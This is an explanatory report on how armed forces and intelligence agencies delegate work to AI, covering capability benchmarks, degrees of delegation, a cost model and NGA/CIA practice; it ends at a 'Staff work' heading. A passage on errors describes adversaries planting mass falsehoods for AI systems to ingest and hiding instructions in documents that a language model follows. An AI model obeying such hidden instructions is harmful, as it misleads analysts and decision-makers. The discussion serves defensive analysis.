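# Military and intelligence uses of highly capable AI, and what restraint agreements can limit

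## What do highly capable AI, delegation and restraint agreements mean?

Armed forces and intelligence services have used artificial intelligence (AI) for decades, mostly for one narrow job at a time. In the 1990s the United States planned the transport of troops and supplies with a program called the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used image-recognition software to find and classify possible targets in surveillance data. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now offer more general models. One model can summarise messages, write software and suggest a plan of operations, and a state can license it without building its own. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a Harvard study-group paper, traces this history and finds no global agreement that regulates military AI.

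A restraint agreement is any agreement between states to limit the development, possession or use of AI systems. Governments do discuss such agreements, and proposals range from a ban on certain weapons to a pause in building stronger models. The practical effect of any agreement would depend on how good the systems are at a given job and how much of that job people let them do alone. Public debate tends to confuse these two factors.

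### Professional-level AI

An AI system is professional-level at a job if it does that job about as well as a skilled human in it, even if it is hopeless at others. This is less demanding than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) defines as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. For example, an intelligence service could hand over its translation to a system that translates well but is not AGI.

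Researchers call the uneven pattern of AI abilities a "jagged frontier". Negele and colleagues describe models of 2025 that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, while models of the same generation struggled to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo. The unevenness persists in newer models, even within a single occupation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update of November 2026, covers the company's own AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps by using software tools. (Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* gives the example of an ordinary generative tool that suggests when to visit Italy and an agent that also books the flights.) OpenAI estimates that its agents, working by themselves, succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring the training of a model, 35% of those that involved launching it, and 25% of those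 that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

The best-known independent measurement is the "time horizon" from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the work as fast as they can. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, showing how the likelihood of success falls as tasks get longer, and reads off the task lengths at which the predicted success rate is 50% and 80%.

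The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Even at a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and a quarter, always solved about a third, always failed another third and had mixed results on the rest.

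A short formula, which METR (2026) gives in a note on its modelling, connects the two percentages. Let h be the 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve for a particular model. Then, for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% success, the bracket equals 1/4. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its tracker in May 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts its 80% horizon at about 4 hours, which fits a β of 1. At 99% success, the same curve would give about ten minutes. This is only an extrapolation, since METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Still, it illustrates the AI critic Gary Marcus's objection, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, that a graph based on 50% success does not address reliability at all. METR answers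 that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in much the same way, and that it expects the same of stricter ones. Even if so, the stricter horizon starts from a far lower level, which matters to a commander who needs an answer to be right.

METR calls time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The method needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot, and METR is running out of hard ones. The problem was already visible with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, but *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), pointed to a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The speed of progress is more certain than the level. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time changed by less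 than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples also don't represent equal gains in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

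METR's next results appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, when models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

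METR advises caution in applying such results to a real workplace. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and the people it compares AI with are closer to new hires than to staff who know the project. Naam is much more sceptical. From figures that Google and OpenAI have published about their own staff's use of AI, he estimates 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer. Part of that gap is an artefact, because insiders need less time for a task than METR's newcomers do (Naam allows for as much as a tenfold difference), and his benchmark figures are projections from a general capability index, not METR measurements. The rest of the gap appears real. OpenAI puts its agents' success at 46% on tasks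 of two to four hours, while Naam's estimate implies that they still fail a fifth of tasks lasting about 16 minutes. None of these figures directly measures performance in intelligence analysis or targeting. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and a high score in programming is weak evidence about any particular military job.

### Five degrees of delegation

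Delegation means giving a task to an AI system. A state may limit an excellent system to giving advice or let a crude one act alone, so a system's capability does not determine how much the state delegates to it. Suppose a satellite photographs a foreign airfield and an intelligence service wants to know whether bombers have arrived. The service could divide the work between an analyst and an AI system in five ways.

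1. Advice. The system outlines 14 shapes that may be aircraft and attaches a probability to each. The analyst examines them and makes the assessment.
2. Draft. The system counts the aircraft, compares the picture with last week's and writes the assessment. The analyst checks it against the image, corrects it and signs.
3. Action after approval. The system also prepares what follows, an alert to the regional command and an order for a second picture. Nothing goes out until the analyst approves it.
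4. Action under supervision. The system sends the alert and the order itself. The analyst watches a running log and can stop or recall an item.
5. Action alone. The system works through several hundred airfields overnight, sending alerts and redirecting satellites, and nobody watches. People learn of a mistake from its consequences.

An AI system that needs approval waits until a person agrees, while a supervised system acts unless a person stops it. If the analyst is distracted, an alert that needs approval is delayed, but a false alert goes out when the analyst only supervises.

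Military writers often speak instead of a human in, on or out of the loop, which corresponds roughly to approval, supervision and action alone. Another common term, decision support, means software that sorts information and proposes options while a person formally decides. It covers advice and drafts, and overlaps with action after approval. The person who formally decides may have little time to do so. An analyst with 2,000 proposals to approve in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each. Project Ploughshares, a Canadian disarmament group, asks whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a targeting decision without being able to understand the reasoning behind it, or supervises a fleet of drones but cannot intervene in real time. Such arrangements are nominally approval and supervision, but in practice may be much closer to action alone.

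An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition includes a weapon whose operator can veto an attack but does not have to approve it. The Belfer Center defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and engages targets without needing real-time human supervision, and a state could argue that this excludes a supervised weapon. The definition negotiators choose therefore determines which weapons a treaty covers.

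### What an agreement can limit

Training builds a model by running vast amounts of text, images and other data through a network and adjusting its internal numbers, billions of them in a large model, until the outputs improve. Inference means running the finished model to do work, such as answering a question or assessing the airfield picture. Both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity, and much of the same hardware can do either.

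Training produces a set of files. Whoever holds them can copy them, move them onto a closed military network and run as many copies of the model as the available compute allows. Ending training therefore does not stop inference. The two are harder to tell apart in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on its successes. The model has to do inference in order to be trained, so an outsider who sees that chips are busy cannot easily tell which activity is under way.

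Agreements can set two kinds of limit. A use limit is a rule on what people may use AI for, such as a ban on AI deciding a nuclear launch. A capability limit is a rule on how powerful AI systems may become, such as a cap on the compute anyone may use to train one model.

If two rival states signed only the launch ban, each could still train models of any size and use them to plan an air campaign, but neither could give even a primitive program authority over the missiles. If they signed only the training cap, each could keep its existing models and let them act alone instead of only drafting assessments. The cap would allow this in any office or weapon system, including nuclear command.

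The two kinds of limit are partly linked. A training cap would hold back uses that need abilities no present model has, but it would not freeze ability at today's level. Marcus thinks much of the recent advance comes from the tools around a model, such as programs that run and check its code. If he is right, engineers could keep improving the system's performance by improving those tools, without a new training run.

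Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. An inspector would look for very different things under the two kinds of limit. A very large training run uses many chips and a lot of power. Switching a system from acting after approval to acting alone may only require changing a single setting in a program on a closed network.

A breakout is a party's secret or sudden move beyond the limits of an agreement. The response window is the time another state has to act after the breakout begins, and late detection shortens it. Suppose a hidden training run needs six months to produce a model that would shift the military balance. If the other side detects the run after four months, it has two months left to protest, prepare or start its own. Breaking a limit on use can be much quicker, because the model already works and only the permission to act is missing, so the window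 could close within minutes.

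## What decides which tasks are handed to AI first?

A general model can summarise a maintenance log or propose a target for an air strike, but an armed force has good reason to trust it with the log first. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues list uses in command, intelligence, autonomous vehicles, logistics, training and back-office support, and note that many of them involve no weapons. Which tasks states hand to AI first depends on the technology, on how serious a mistake would be, and to a surprising extent on whose job the change threatens.

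### Properties that make a task easy to delegate

Work done entirely on a computer is the easiest to hand over. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, finds in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that software tools are simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones. A drone has to carry its own sensors, batteries and chips, and the best object-detection models that fit on such hardware perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. Even Waymo's driverless cars, which have room for bulky equipment and keep to roads the company has validated, need help from remote staff in difficult situations.

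A task is also more likely to be handed to AI early if a person can quickly check the result. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives this as the reason the first AI products to catch on were chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can check in seconds. Military tasks vary widely in how easily they can be checked. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that developers can compare an image classifier's answers with the truth, but have no good way to find out whether a system that warns of surprise attacks works. The Soviet Union built such a system in the 1980s to track supposed signs of an American attack, such as stocks in blood banks and the whereabouts of political leaders. The KGB judged its agents on how much they reported, so the agents fed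 the system worthless data.

Surprise attacks, like much else in war, are also too rare to supply a lot of training data. Waymo's latest dataset covers over 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate. Armed forces have nothing similar, and Scharre (2019) points out in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that they can't test a system under real wartime conditions until there is a war. Their peacetime records may be little better. Steckler quotes the manager of a US Army AI project who complained in 2024 that the service's data was "spread out all over the place" and unlabelled.

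People tolerate more mistakes when they do little harm and can be reversed. A Ukrainian soldier told Steckler that his side does not worry about new equipment failing at the front: "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." Unlike a missile strike, a misfiled message can also be corrected.

Time pressure and a shortage of staff can lead a state to delegate tasks that lack some of these properties. Warships have had an automated mode for missile defence since the 1980s, because several missiles may arrive too fast for the crew to respond. Horowitz (2018) notes in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* that rich countries with small populations often struggle to recruit soldiers, which makes replacing labour with machines attractive. And if an intelligence service collects more messages than its staff could ever read, AI is often the only realistic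 way to get the rest read.

Finally, the law may call for a person to decide. A Pentagon directive requires that weapons allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Steckler calls the wording deliberately loose, but even a loose duty slows delegation. The directive does not apply to tasks such as ordering spare parts, so those are easier to hand to AI.

### A simple test

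Most of these properties fit into one comparison. Delegation pays when:

c_h + e_h·L > c_a + v + e·(1 − d)·L

The left side is the expected cost of having a person do the job, which is the cost of the work, c_h, plus the person's error rate, e_h, times the loss from an uncaught error, L. On the right, c_a is the cost of running the AI system and v is the cost of having someone check its output. The system makes errors at a rate e, and the checker catches a share d of them, so only the remaining 1 − d cause a loss.

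Militaries and intelligence agencies have more reason to hand a task to AI when the work is digital, which makes AI cheaper to use, and when data are plentiful, which lowers its error rate. Easily checked results also favor AI, because checking them takes less effort and catches more errors. The case is stronger still when mistakes can be reversed, which limits the harm they do, and when staff are scarce, which makes human work more expensive.

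The two examples below use invented numbers, with costs in arbitrary units. One task is to sort an intercept (a message that an intelligence service has captured), and the other is to nominate a target (propose it for attack).

| | Sorting an intercept | Nominating a target |
|---|---|---|
| Human cost (c_h) | 20 | 2,000 |
| Human error rate (e_h) | 3% | 2% |
| AI cost (c_a) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Cost of checking (v) | 2 | 500 |
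| AI error rate (e) | 5% | 5% |
| Share of AI errors caught (d) | 80% | 50% or 70% |
| Loss from an uncaught error (L) | 50 | 5,000,000 |
| **Expected cost, person** | **21.5** | **102,000** |
| **Expected cost, AI and checker** | **2.6** | **125,510 or 75,510** |

With intercepts, the AI system makes more mistakes than the analyst but still costs about an eighth as much, because nearly all the cost was labour. Checking its work costs 2 units and prevents an expected loss of 2 units (5% × 80% × 50), so the service would do just as well without the checker. Checking is worthwhile only if its cost (v) is less than the expected loss it prevents (e·d·L). If the system's error rate fell to 4%, the service would save money by dismissing the checker. Low-stakes work therefore tends to shift to AI acting alone as the systems improve, without anyone deciding that it should.

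For targets, labour costs hardly matter, because the person's work costs 2,000 units while their errors cause an expected loss of 100,000. The result depends on whether the AI system and its checker together let through fewer errors than the person would. A checker who catches half the AI system's errors leaves an error rate of 2.5%, which is worse than the person's 2%, while one who catches 70% leaves 1.5%. The break-even catch rate is about 59%, so with the same AI system, the quality of checking decides whether delegation makes sense here.

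*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses a very similar choice, but also counts the work of redoing a task when a checker catches an error, which the simple test leaves out. If the person redoes the work with their usual effort and error rate, the break-even point for targets moves only slightly, to catching about 61% of errors. In this model, partial delegation is never better than both extremes, so a tiny difference in the ability to catch errors can change the best choice from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. For example, an officer who catches 58% of errors should nominate targets personally, while a colleague who catches 63% should leave it to the system.

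Huang and colleagues also show that a worker can gain from delegation while the employer loses, because the two bear different shares of the damage. In the target example with a 50% catch rate, delegating is the better choice for anyone who would lose less than 298,000 units from an uncaught error. If the officer personally bears only a hundredth of the full loss, or 50,000 units, the comparison is between 3,000 units for doing the work and 1,760 for delegating it. The officer therefore delegates, although the force is worse off. This can happen even if the officer is diligent and doesn't place too much trust in the AI. The model is theoretical, and Huang and colleagues had medicine, finance and law in mind, but the incentive would be the same in a military headquarters.

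Nobody has published a reliable catch rate for military targeting, and the evidence on human checkers is discouraging. Scharre cites two incidents in 2003 in which the highly automated US Patriot air defence system fired on friendly forces, although people could have stopped it. In an experiment he describes, participants followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building even after the experimenters had told them it was broken. Huang and colleagues cite studies in which scrutiny weakened under time pressure and mental load. A commander who uses AI to generate many more proposals may therefore also lower the catch rate, d, and a rate measured at ten proposals a day is a poor guide to the rate at a thousand.

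The formula omits several things that matter in war. It accounts for speed only when a person is too slow to succeed at all, such as someone who reacts after the missile has landed and so has an error rate of 100%. It also has no term for an opponent's choices. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, has asked how the United States would respond if its competitors let machines make faster but worse decisions. Each side might then delegate a task that both would have preferred to leave to people.

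The formula can't account for legal requirements either. If a rule requires a person to decide, a force can't satisfy it by showing that the machine's expected cost is lower. The formula also omits moral responsibility, because L measures the damage but not who answers for it. Finally, it uses averages, while a software fault can repeat the same mistake until someone notices. In 2012 a faulty algorithm at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million within 45 minutes.

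### A predicted order

Applying the test to the main kinds of military work gives roughly the following order. This order is a prediction from the properties above, not a record of what states have done.

1. Office work, such as translation, summaries and forms. It is digital and quick to check, and mistakes are usually cheap to correct.
2. Sorting intelligence. Data are plentiful and staff are short, but checkers rarely see what the system has discarded, so missed items are harder to catch than false alarms.
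3. Writing software and defending networks. Programs can test much of the output, and attacks move quickly. A bad change can disable a system that people depend on.
4. Logistics and maintenance. Peacetime bureaucracy supplies good records and clear goals, though errors eventually turn into missing fuel or broken engines.
5. Drafting plans. A system can produce options cheaply, but officers disagree about what makes a plan good, and only a war would show who was right.
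6. Nominating targets. Errors are lethal and irreversible, and everything depends on the checker.
7. Strategic warning and nuclear launch. There is almost no relevant data, no realistic test and no acceptable error.

Urgency can lead militaries to automate a task sooner. They automated missile defence decades ago despite the high stakes, and Scharre expects the fastest adoption of AI in cyber operations, where software already acts at machine speed.

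Early practice broadly fits this pattern. Government Executive (2024) reported a Pentagon official as saying that the department first used the new tools mostly for mundane tasks. By August 2026 Steckler found mainly narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, logistics and targeting. Targeting is further along than the list suggests. This is probably partly because much of the work is sorting images, as in Project Maven, which a force can delegate while a person keeps the decision to strike. Another reason is that each force sets L for itself, so one that gives little weight to killing the wrong people will find delegation worthwhile much sooner.

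### Does AI make human judgment more valuable?

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. Judgment means deciding what is worth having and what is worth avoiding, including how bad a wrong strike would be. When a good gets cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as when cheaper bread increases sales of butter. Machine learning similarly makes prediction easier, and more predictions create more occasions on which someone has to decide what to do about them.

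They allow an exception when a commander can define in advance which action should follow each prediction, because one human judgment then covers thousands of cases and a machine can do the rest. They sort military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether people can specify the judgment beforehand. Logistics and administration meet both conditions, so they suit automation. Intelligence and planning have plentiful data but require difficult judgments, so people and machines should work together. When the goal is clear but data are scarce, automation is tempting but dangerous, and their example is a weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops. Strategy and command stay with people because data are scarce and the judgments can't be specified beforehand.

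Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, also expect an enemy facing a force that predicts well to make prediction harder, by poisoning data or adopting tactics the system has never seen. US Marines once fooled an AI surveillance camera by hiding in cardboard boxes. The enemy therefore has partial control over e in the test. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that war may lack both the good data and the clear judgment that AI needs, and that relying on AI will make people more important in war.

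That argument assumes a machine that only predicts, but an AI agent also makes choices as it works. An agent told to find out whether bombers have reached an airfield has to choose which sources to search, what to believe when they conflict, and when to stop looking. Goldfarb and Lindsay would count many of these choices as judgment calls that need a person each time. Catalini and colleagues argue that agents increasingly take over the judgment that economic models reserve for people. They think people's capacity to verify what agents have done remains scarce, and that competition pushes organisations to deploy agents without verifying them. Their paper is a theoretical model with some very bold forecasts, but the airfield example also suggests that agents take over judgment.

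For now, METR's finding that models do worse on work that calls for judgment supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, though it is unclear how long this will last for the small choices within a task. Their case is much stronger for the choice of goals. Scharre recounts an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis, when American leaders decided in advance to attack if the Soviets shot down a US reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but changed their minds when it happened. An agent that predicted and obeyed perfectly would have carried out the attack. A more capable agent would not solve this problem, because the leaders themselves did not know what they would want until the moment came.

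### Why armed forces adopt slowly

A task can pass the test easily and still stay with people for years. Horowitz, a political scientist who later ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities, explains such delays with his adoption capacity theory, which holds that how fast a military innovation spreads depends on its financial and organisational requirements. The financial requirements depend partly on the cost of each unit and whether the technology has a commercial market. The organisational requirements are greater when the innovation changes what a force sees as its central task or threatens the people with the highest status.

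Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918, but because it was the world's best at using battleships, it saw aircraft mainly as spotters for their guns. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. Horowitz expected AI to follow the same pattern. He thought software that analyses drone footage would spread easily because it displaces no high-status job. By contrast, the US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from carriers and land on them by itself, and he attributes this partly to bureaucratic politics.

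Greater accuracy does not guarantee adoption either. Prediction markets and polls of forecasters often predict better than traditional analysis, but US intelligence agencies do not use them systematically. For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed national security professionals about the reasons. These methods need no advanced technology, so a purely technical explanation is unconvincing.

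Steckler builds on Horowitz's theory and describes how an organisation can adopt a technology without changing. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, and treated the drones as extra sensors for the pilots. The Shadow took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle. Some units deployed without theirs, yet the Army kept the programme until 2025, partly because its culture rewarded officers who reported success. Distrust can also stop a tool just before it is used. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthis in 2024, a US warship captain postponed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat.

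The financial barrier to using AI agents is low. They have a large commercial market, and *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes running dozens of them on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis. Individual use can also spread quickly. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil service reached 1.5 million users in six months. Neither running agents nor individual use requires a unit to reorganise. David Markowitz, the Army's chief data officer, says in GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Officials Say Agentic AI Success Hinges on Data Integration* that speed has depended less on having the best algorithm than on how easily agents fit into existing work.

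The organisational barrier may be higher for agents than for earlier software. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls for smaller, AI-enabled staffs in place of a headquarters model that dates to Napoleon. Smaller staffs would remove posts through which officers now advance. If Horowitz is right, agents will spread fast as assistants but slowly as replacements for staff officers, even where they do the work equally well.

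War could change this. Ukraine has cut its testing and approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks. Steckler expects a war with a major power to remove political and bureaucratic obstacles first, while shortages of batteries, chips and other components persist. Those shortages would limit drones more than agents, which need no new airframes, although agents still need data centres and electricity. An armed force under attack might therefore take only weeks to delegate staff work that it had resisted delegating for years in peacetime.

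## Which office and intelligence work is going to AI first?

Most of the intelligence work that AI now does is sorting, translating and drafting, with a person responsible for the result. The clearest exception is at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), a US agency of about 16,000 people that draws intelligence from satellite pictures and other imagery. By mid-2025 it was sending out some reports that no human had touched, according to its director. Much of the evidence comes from officials who describe their own programmes and seldom give error rates, so it is better evidence of what agencies have delegated than of how well AI does the work.

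### From collection to a combined picture

Intelligence services first decide where to point their satellites and other sensors, and there is little public evidence that AI makes this choice. The NRO (National Reconnaissance Office), which runs US spy satellites, says it has added over 200 satellites in two years and uses AI to deliver data "at machine speed", but that AI works on pictures the satellites have already taken.

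Translation comes next for much foreign material. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that the CIA tested 300 AI projects in a year, in areas including data processing and translation. Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was also using AI by 2024, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). A machine translation is formally a draft, which a linguist can compare with the original. But if a service has few linguists for a language, the analyst may see only the machine's version. The service is then in effect letting the system act alone, and nobody will notice if it drops a "not".

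In *Transforming Terrain*, a public Council on Foreign Relations interview, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who directed NGA until November 2025, explained how analysts train computer vision (software that recognises objects in pictures). Analysts with decades of experience mark objects in images, the model learns from the marks, and their corrections keep refining it. Whitworth compared this with an airport face check, where the traveller cooperates and the face fills about 80% of the picture. NGA looks for things that people are trying to hide and that fill about 0.00002% of the picture, a figure he had deliberately made imprecise.

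Twenty pixels make up one part in five million of a 100-million-pixel image. Suppose software examines five million patches of that size, one of which contains a missile launcher, and wrongly flags one empty patch in a million. It will raise about five false alarms, so even if it also finds the launcher, five out of six alerts will be wrong. An analyst can dismiss those false alarms much faster than search the whole image. Delegating the search is therefore worthwhile even though most alerts are false, provided the software rarely misses anything.

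In her written testimony to Congress, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture* (2026), Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, describes analysts who use automatic detection to decide what to examine first. In the terms used earlier, this is advice. She expects the volume of data NGA takes in to more than triple by fiscal year 2032. Unless the workforce grows as fast, analysts will have to trust the software to discard more. NGA vets some models before wide use. MeriTalk's *NGA expands Maven AI system in Year of AI, Whitworth says* reports that the agency had formally accredited two, using set evaluation criteria and a standard "model card" for each.

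A service then has to combine what different sensors and agencies have found. The main American tool for this is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds and which grew out of Project Maven. (NGA Maven, the image-recognition software, is a separate toolkit that feeds data into the system.) Breaking Defense (2025) describes a single screen that combines satellite intelligence, reports on the readiness of friendly units, and social media posts, and lets planners choose which data they see. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists the Joint Staff, the combatant commands (the headquarters that run US operations), parts of the intelligence community and NATO allies among the system's users. By March 2026 the system also included a language model, Anthropic's chatbot (Defense One, 2026). People still interpret the combined picture, but the software influences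 what they notice. The same screen also supports target nomination.

### Who writes the report?

In an April 2026 speech, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The agency plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysis software to pick out trends, edit text, compare drafts with the agency's standards and "help draft key judgments". It aims to do this within two years, according to Semafor. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

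Ellis also said the tools would not do the thinking for analysts. That is hard to reconcile with having the tools draft key judgments, which are the conclusions at the top of an assessment and often the only part a busy minister reads. An analyst who starts from a machine's conclusion has to find a reason to reject it, which is different from reaching a conclusion independently.

Accounts of the CIA's first AI report differ on how much people contributed. Defense One says only that AI generated it, while Semafor says that no human was involved and that it may be the first such report. NGA may well have produced one earlier. Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* reports that in June 2025 Whitworth said the agency had adopted a template that labels AI products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). He said the products reached combatant commanders, the defense secretary and the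 president, who needed to know that what they were seeing "has not been touched by human hands".

The label includes a matrix that shows whether a machine did the "exploitation" (working out what is in the image) or the "dissemination" (sending out the result). If software only forwards an analyst's identification of the aircraft at an airfield, little can go wrong beyond a misdirected message, but when software also identifies the aircraft, its mistakes reach the commander directly. NGA has not released the template or the full text of the disclosures, so outsiders can't tell how many products fall into each group.

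Later in 2025 Whitworth set a further goal for Maven to begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence, produced with language models, by June 2026. It is unclear whether NGA met that date. Bredenkamp's April 2026 testimony does not mention wholly machine-generated products. In May she promised a framework for becoming an "AI first organization", but Via Satellite's report on that speech, *Enabled by AI, NGA Director Focused on Mission, Transformation, and Workforce* (2026), does not mention the June deadline. Machine-generated products were already in circulation a year before the deadline, but the use of language models to write them remains unconfirmed.

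Whitworth also said that a human may need to double-check a model's output in situations such as targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. In the Council on Foreign Relations interview, he had used the same three terms to sum up NGA's entire mission. If everything in those areas needed a human check, AI could do almost nothing alone, so NGA must be drawing the line within each area. It might plausibly let AI alone report a routine count of ships in a harbour, but have a person check a report that the fleet is about to sail. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, argues that commanders and analysts remain accountable even when nobody explicitly decided to strike. For a wholly machine-generated report, an agency would have to name the accountable analyst in advance.

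Dissemination also involves deciding which allies may see a report. Maven has a tool that tracks the rules on disclosure to foreign partners and sends releasable products to their networks automatically. If it sends a secret to the wrong government, a person can't undo the mistake in the next report, as they could with a wrong assessment.

### Forecasts

Intelligence services also have to say what will happen next, and here there is a good way to compare people with machines. The forecaster gives a probability p, and the outcome o is later recorded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is then:

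(p − o)²

A lower Brier score means a more accurate forecast. Someone who gives a coup an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In a fair test, people and models answer the same questions at the same time, before anyone knows the outcomes. Otherwise, a model's training data may include the outcomes.

A forecasting system can have a good average score and still be useless for warning. If one country in 100 has a coup each year, a program that gives every country a 1% chance scores about 0.01, close to a perfect score of 0, but it never singles out the country in danger. To show that AI can warn of rare events, an agency would need to report how often its system raised the alarm before such events and how often it raised false alarms.

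Public statements about AI forecasting in the agencies mostly describe ambitions. In a notice to industry, NGA said it plans to seek technology in fiscal 2027 that would move it towards "autonomous, predictive" geospatial intelligence. The notice is not evidence that such a system would forecast better than the agency's analysts. Even if AI were proven to forecast better, the agencies might be slow to adopt it, as their neglect of prediction markets suggests.

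### Errors in finished intelligence

A language model can invent a fact and present it as fluently as a true one. Invented facts are especially hard to catch in intelligence work, because secret reporting often contains claims that the reader can't look up. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets US standards for analysis, addresses the problem indirectly by requiring analysts to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. If a draft links every statement to a source document, a checker can see whether the document supports it. This takes time, and an analyst who checks only a sample will miss some invented facts.

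The CIA's plan to have AI check drafts against these standards would help with form. Software can easily spot a paragraph without a source or a forecast without a level of confidence, but it has much more trouble telling whether the source was lying. Reports written by people also fall short of the standards. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) retracted or substantially revised 19 products that it judged had not met them. An outside board had found these by reviewing hundreds of reports from the past decade, nearly all of which must predate the agency's first AI-generated report.

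Adversaries have long planted false information for analysts to find, and they can plant more of it when an AI system processes the material. To mislead a human analyst, an adversary has to guess what that person reads. If a system takes in social media posts, as Maven does, the adversary can publish thousands of consistent falsehoods and expect the system to process them all. A document can also contain instructions that are hidden from human readers but that a language model follows. Analysts are still required to assess their sources, but a summary that merges 5,000 posts into one sentence no longer shows that they all came from one place.

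The most serious weakness may be that one model's error can be repeated across many reports. Suppose five analysts write separately about the same weapons programme, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five rely on one model's reading of the same photograph, it is one in ten. A minister who sees five reports that agree will feel equally confident in both cases. Labels like NGA's can show that a machine was involved, but they would also have to name the model and the inputs for readers to see that the five reports rest on the same reading. An agency could also have a different model, or an analyst who has not seen the first answer, re-examine a share of the evidence, though this would give up some of the savings that made delegation attractive.

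### Why human sources come later

The CIA's main work abroad is to recruit and manage people who pass on secrets. AI can help with supporting tasks, such as searching for candidates, comparing a source's claims with other reporting, or writing up a meeting. Ellis's plans mostly concern this kind of support, and Semafor expects AI to speed up the analysis of what human spies collect.

The relationship itself has few of the properties that make a task easy to delegate. A physicist who considers betraying a government wants someone to protect their family if something goes wrong, and a program can't credibly promise that. There are few recorded cases to train on, and intelligence services guard those records closely. Feedback is slow, since a double agent may pass on true material for years before the first important lie. A mistake can also get the source killed. Some people quoted in Defense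 One even think AI may revive old-fashioned tradecraft. That is plausible, because if software can monitor phones and forge messages cheaply, a private conversation between two people who know each other becomes more valuable.

### Staff work

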